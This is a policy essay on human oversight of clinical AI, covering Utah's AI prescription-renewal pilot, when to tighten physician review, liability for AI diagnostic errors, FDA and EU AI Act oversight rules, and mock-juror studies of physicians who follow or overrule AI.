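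Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10 percent. Axios also reports 250 per class. After 250 renewals without an error in a class, the error rate for that class could still be 1.2 percent. But 250 patients spread over 191 drugs would average only 1.3 per drug, which would show almost nothing about any one drug.

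Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes the board's clinical objection that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and of whether the drug still works. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that several members also worried that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient.

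Part of this objection applies equally to physicians. Doctronic points out in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The company has an interest in saying so, but anyone who has had a prescription renewed by phone will recognise the practice. The AI has to ask about side effects, other drugs and allergies at each renewal, which is more than some patients are asked now.

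The objection is stronger for problems that patients can't feel. A person taking a drug for high blood pressure may truthfully report feeling fine while the drug damages their kidneys, which only a blood test would reveal. The safeguard is a rule that a physician must evaluate patients at regular intervals, in person or by video. This addresses much of the board's concern if the AI enforces the rule and checks that the necessary tests are recent, but very little of it if the AI relies on what the patient types.

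The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, provided physicians were really reviewing the cases, but it doesn't show that the later phases will be safe. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

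Medical Economics (2026) reported in May that early results suggested the program was working. When the AI and the reviewing physician disagreed, the potential risk to the patient ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate", according to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. But this counts only the errors that the physician noticed. If she and the AI both overlooked a dangerous interaction, the data would show the case as an agreement.

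Doctronic has to report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI, separately for renewals it granted and renewals it refused. A high agreement rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that the physicians approve whatever they see. The state could tell the difference by adding test cases with known errors to the physicians' queue. If physicians catch 45 of 50 errors, a high agreement rate is good evidence that the system is safe. If they catch only 15, the state should not use that rate to justify moving to the next phase. The state would have to mark the test cases so that none could reach a pharmacy.

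### When to tighten review again

Under the American Medical Association's October framework, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). By the same reasoning, an AI should lose some of that authority when the evidence no longer applies. Liu and Liu propose that a service withhold, downgrade or suspend an AI's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. Utah can modify or cancel its renewal pilot, but a clinic needs to decide in advance what would lead it to restrict an AI.

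Five hundred good decisions are weak evidence about how a service will perform with a new model or new instructions. Penda designed AI Consult to work with any model, but the randomised trial tested only one version of GPT-4o. Under the strictest policy, physicians would return to approving every case after each update and start the count again. A service with 40 patients a week needs about three months to reach 500, so if its developer updates the model every three months, it will hardly ever get to the last stage. A reasonable compromise is to rerun stored cases on the new version first. If it makes nearly the same decisions, a short period of full approval is enough. If its decisions change substantially, the count should start again.

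**New patients or new treatments.** If Nolla added antibiotic tablets to its list of creams, the earlier record would provide little evidence about them. The same is true when a service for adults opens to teenagers. Only the new patients or treatments need full review, and the rest can continue as before.

**A serious error, or more disagreements than usual**

After one serious injury, physicians should go back to approving similar cases before release until someone has found the cause. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If physicians check 20 cases a week and an update raises the error rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, they would need about 300 cases, or 15 weeks, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one error. A service should therefore review far more cases than usual in the weeks after a change, and follow up complaints, calls from pharmacists and hospital visits.

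Warning signs that physicians have stopped properly reviewing cases include approvals that take a few seconds, a fall in the number of planted errors they catch, and escalated cases that wait for days. Requiring more review from the same people under the same conditions would only produce more cursory approvals. The service has to give them more time or fewer cases, or find other reviewers.

Tightening review also requires having enough physicians available. In the hypothetical service with 1,000 cases a week, returning from a 10 percent audit to approval of every case would raise physicians' work from 5 hours a week to 50. A company that has let its reviewers go can't make that change at short notice, so it should either keep enough of them on call or agree in advance to stop accepting patients until it can find enough reviewers.

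## Who is responsible when the model is wrong

An online clinic has a physician approve a model's diagnoses before patients see them, and gives her two minutes for each. One morning she approves twenty correct diagnoses in a row. In the twenty-first, the model mistakes a man's blood clot for a strained chest muscle. The transcript mentions his swollen calf near the end, but it doesn't mention his flight because the model never asked about travel. She approves the diagnosis, and he collapses that night.

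The error reached the patient for several reasons. The model made the wrong diagnosis, its developer released a model that doesn't reliably ask about travel, the clinic set the two-minute limit, and the physician approved the draft. The patient might have got his scan if any one of these had been different.

The clinic could have prevented the error more easily than the physician. She could have stopped the draft if she had noticed the calf and thought about it, but she had little time and had just seen twenty good answers. That run was weaker evidence than it felt, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time will get twenty in a row right 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 30 cases an hour, the same model will produce an error about every 40 minutes. Even noticing the calf might not have been enough. DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which medical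 professionals judged how well a treatment worked in patients whom an AI had misclassified. They tended to trust the AI even when the results contradicted it. The clinic could have allowed ten minutes for chest pain or sent every such patient straight to a physician.

Whoever is answerable to the patient owes him an explanation and help in putting things right. The physician is answerable because she approved his diagnosis, even if most physicians would have approved it too. The clinic is also answerable and, unlike the physician, it can explain the two-minute limit.

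Legal liability means that a court can make someone pay. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonable physician would have done, and that this caused the harm. The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) argues that what is expected of a prudent psychiatrist increasingly includes how she oversees AI. It also criticizes vendors' terms for putting the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. Such terms bind the clinician who accepted them, not the patient, who could still try to sue the developer. But the physician may find it hard to recover anything from the company best placed to fix the model.

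### What the physician is there for

Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, described almost exactly this case to Wachter. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he recalls her asking whether it is fair to make physicians the human in the loop when the AI is so human-like that they have learned to trust it. In her example, the AI is right twenty times and then wrong, and the patient sues the physician.

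Physicians already accept this kind of risk when they supervise trainees, but a supervisor can ask a trainee why he ruled out a clot, learns over months which trainees are careless, and usually finds out what happened to the patient. The physician in the online clinic has none of these advantages. It is unfair to blame her for missing a rare error that most people would miss under the same conditions. Blaming her would be much fairer if she had time to check and knew the model's record on chest pain, but refused to use that time or knowledge.

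Whether she is a good safeguard also depends on what the clinic wants her to do. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, a law professor's contribution to a book on the economics of health AI, points out that people have different and often unstated purposes for the physician in the loop:

- A system's designers may want her to make its results more accurate overall.
- A patient may want her to put his own outcome first, whatever that does to the average.
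- Patients may also want a person involved because they find a decision by a machine undignified.
- Physicians may want to stay in control because their jobs and prestige depend on it.

A two-minute approval serves most of these purposes badly. It may lower accuracy, and it can do little to protect the patient's dignity because it involves no contact between patient and physician. It does keep a physician formally in control. A clinic that never states the purpose of its review can keep paying for one that provides only formal control.

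Price also argues that designers and regulators imagine a reviewer with plenty of time and training, while real clinicians are short of time and tired of computer work. A system that depends on such a reviewer will fail without one. He adds that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarce, so some systems need to be safe no matter who uses them.

### The case for leaving the decision with physicians

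Parsons and Rodman's commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News summarises, is about what comes after the diagnosis, so their argument doesn't depend on physicians being better at diagnosis. Suppose an 84-year-old woman has the same clot, lives alone and falls about once a month. A blood thinner lowers her risk of another clot but raises her risk of a fatal bleed after a fall. Trials mostly enrolled people unlike her, and she may care more about staying in her own home than about either risk. Parsons and Rodman argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine for such a patient, and that someone must take responsibility for that decision.

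They think a clinician has to own the decision because she has a stake in the result. A physician who will have to answer for a decision weighs it differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again also considers how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. But they say the clinician owns the decision only if she still reasons about it herself. By that standard, the physician in the online clinic doesn't own the diagnosis of a strained muscle, even though her name is on it. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) similarly argues that clicking "sign" on a machine-drafted note doesn't make a clinician its author.

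The American Medical Association takes a similar position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it released in August. The framework lists five enduring responsibilities: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology, and training the next generation. Under clinical judgement, physicians remain responsible for balancing risks and for making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals. In the association's view, patients will rely on physicians for accountability that technology alone can't provide.

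The framework is less rigid than the association's public statements. Its stated aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today, and it allows some responsibilities to move to other staff, patients or technology. In June, by contrast, the association adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, as Physicians Practice (2026) reports. The framework also gives physicians a central role in deciding which tasks they keep. They know the work best, but they also have the interest in control that Price describes, so patients and hospitals should have a real say too.

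### Accountability without a second opinion

The main reply is that someone can be responsible for a result without having checked it. A physician who treats a patient for low potassium doesn't repeat the test herself. If the laboratory's analyser was faulty, the hospital or the manufacturer is responsible for the error. Few people think patients would be better off if physicians adjusted each result by eye so that a named person was responsible for it.

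If review makes diagnoses worse, keeping it for the sake of accountability harms patients. When a physician's review lowers a model's accuracy from 90 to 86 percent, as in the earlier example, 40 more patients in every 1,000 get a wrong diagnosis so that a physician can sign off on every case. A patient harmed by one of those errors has someone to complain to, but would have preferred the right diagnosis. This argument fails if the physician mostly removes grave errors and adds trivial ones, which remains possible.

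Institutions can take on much of the accountability. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a *JAMA* Viewpoint, lists duties for hospitals, including testing a tool on local data, auditing it regularly for bias and reporting safety events confidentially to an independent body. In a September position paper described by epocrates, the American College of Physicians also calls local governance essential, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still reviews few AI devices in any depth. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises a more far-reaching proposal by Ben Green, who has studied human oversight of government algorithms. He would replace oversight by individuals with oversight by institutions, which would have to justify and evaluate a system and then submit it to democratic review.

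Developers can have a stake as well. A model has nothing to lose, but the company that sells it can lose money, customers and its permission to operate. This partly weakens Parsons and Rodman's argument. But a company mostly cares about its error rate over thousands of patients, and it has no equivalent of a physician who will see this woman again in two weeks. Its lawyers will also try to limit what it owes.

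The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Whether the man has a clot has a right answer, and if a physician's review makes that answer less reliable, her accountability is a poor reason to keep the review. Whether the 84-year-old should take a blood thinner depends on what she values. The case for involving a physician is strongest in that kind of decision, and the physician can help with it without having the power to overrule a diagnosis. But the patient bears the risk, so some patients may reasonably prefer to decide with a model's help and no physician.

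### What US law expects a clinician to be able to check

American federal law treats some diagnostic software as a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram, and it must work with medical information, give recommendations to a health professional, and let her independently review the basis for them so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency currently interprets these conditions. Unlike the statute, the guidance isn't binding.

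For independent review, the FDA recommends that the developer tell the clinician, in plain language:

- whom the software is for, and which patients
- what information it needs, and of what quality
- how the developer built and tested it, on what data and with what results
- what is missing or unusual in this patient's data

The last item would have been the most useful in the online clinic. A note that the model had not asked about travel takes five seconds to read. But more information isn't always better. Price describes experiments by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato in which physicians who got a lot of accurate information about a model's recommendations did better than the model alone. Physicians who got only a little information, or a lot that was only partly accurate, did worse than the model.

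Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review its answer. A program that estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack may be exempt from device rules, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is not. A model that sorts patients with sudden chest pain would very probably be a device. But this rule covers only urgency that comes from the patient's illness. If a clinic allows two minutes for a case that could safely wait until tomorrow, the software may still be exempt, even though the clinician has no more time to review the answer than in an emergency.

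The FDA has also relaxed its policy on software that offers a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, as Price explains, software had to offer more than one recommendation, because people tend to defer to a single one. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of its examples is a program that gives a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable. This is sensible if the program is right about the alternatives, but if it is wrong, the clinician has no list that might remind her of the correct diagnosis, such as an embolism.

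Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers instead of professionals meets the definition of a medical device. But the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products, so not every device has been reviewed. General chatbots are harder to classify, because the definition depends on a product's intended purpose and a developer can say that its chatbot isn't meant for diagnosis. In August the agency issued a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices somewhat as examiners assess physicians. According to Axios, however, the question of who is liable for AI errors remains largely unaddressed.

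### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so the article doesn't require a physician to approve every output.

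None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they will apply from 2 August 2028. That later date could matter less, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed a reform of medical device law that would also change the Act's list of regulated products.

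Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A developer could therefore avoid the oversight rules for a while by continuing to sell an old model, even when newer models would be better for patients.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in criticising AI output and still followed many planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Even with a clear warning and a stop button from the developer, the physician in the online clinic would still have only two minutes.

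American states regulate the practice of medicine, and their laws differ. A 2025 Texas law lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. Utah's renewal pilot protects some named prescribers from professional discipline, which is separate from a patient's lawsuit.

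These arrangements still assume that a licensed person is involved. The Cicero Institute's model bill would let the company itself hold the licence, which would at least make clear who answers for an error. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) cites that bill and a December 2025 presidential order against state laws that obstruct national AI policy. The order can't repeal those laws, but it makes their future less certain.

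### How mock jurors judge physicians

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and those that don't can take years, so researchers have tested invented cases on members of the public. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain that an AI had flagged. In the story, the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent damage (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, while in the other he had also read it beforehand.

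The table combines this study with an earlier experiment by the same team on the same invented case. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports this study, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the earlier one.

| What the jurors read | Share against the radiologist | Source |
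|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the bleed; radiologist read the scan once and missed it | nearly 75% | Penn State |
| AI flagged the bleed; radiologist read the scan before and after, and missed it | 53% | Penn State |
| AI and radiologist both missed the bleed | 50% | Brown University |
| The same, but jurors knew how often the AI's all-clear is wrong | about 33% | Brown University |

The second reading lowered the share by about 22 points. If the two groups were of equal size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the patient was no better off, because the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. The jurors were judging how carefully he had worked, which is reasonable, but a clinic could add a second reading to protect itself in court without knowing whether the extra reading catches more bleeds.

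In an older experiment on treatment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice, according to HealthExec. Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021) explains that the AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard drug dose, that the patient was harmed every time, and that participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. They were more lenient if the treatment was standard and if the physician had followed the AI. A physician who accepted advice to give standard care reduced her risk of liability. One who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care did not reduce hers, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

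Both studies collected individual opinions about short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. Attitudes to AI have also probably changed since 2021. But both teams found that disagreeing with the AI made a physician look worse when the patient came to harm.

### When agreeing is the safer choice

The jurors' answers give a rough idea of how sure a physician would have to be before overruling a model, if she cared only about lawsuits. Let q be the probability that the model is wrong, a the chance that she loses in court after accepting a wrong answer, and b the chance that she loses after overruling a right one. Accepting carries a risk of qa and overruling a risk of (1 − q)b, so overruling is safer only if

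q > b / (a + b).

With a at 0.50 and b at 0.75, she should overrule the model only if she is more than 60 percent sure it is wrong. If she has recorded her own reading first, b falls to 0.53 and the threshold drops to 51 percent, which removes nearly all of the pressure to agree. The calculation combines results from two experiments and assumes that both mistakes are equally harmful, so the exact figures mean little. Still, it suggests that recording a judgement before opening the model's draft protects a physician legally, whether or not it improves her diagnosis.

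Fear of lawsuits probably makes physicians correct fewer of the model's errors and change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time, and a physician hired to catch its errors corrects 34 percent of its wrong answers and changes 10 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, the rates in the CORA study. Accuracy after her review is 87 percent. If fear makes her less willing to do that job and halves both rates, accuracy rises to 91 percent, which is slightly better for patients but still below the model's own accuracy.

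When the model flags a possible disease, the pressure is instead to order more tests. BMJ Future Health (2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and defend her reasons, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Most physicians would order the biopsy. Grayson Baird, one of the *Nature Health* researchers, warns in the Penn State announcement that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests, and that everyone pays for them.

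Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a *JAMA Health Forum* brief that calls the physician's position "no-win" because hospitals expect her to rely on tools whose workings she can't see, while she remains fully accountable. It warns that the strain could lead to burnout and more errors.

Developers and clinics have more incentive to have a physician present than to have her review well. Federal law treats a product that advises patients directly as a device, but may exempt a similar one that advises a clinician. In California, a message need not be labelled as machine-written if a provider has reviewed it. When something goes wrong, the physician's signature gives the patient's lawyer someone else to sue. A company gets all three benefits from a two-minute approval, even one that makes the diagnoses worse.

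Contracts could change this. The KevinMD article on vendors calls for them to state what their product is for, make clear claims about its performance and indemnify clinicians against losses caused by the model's own errors. Contracts could also make the clinic cover claims that arise from its two-minute limit, which would give it a financial reason to plant test errors in the queue and find out how many its physicians catch.
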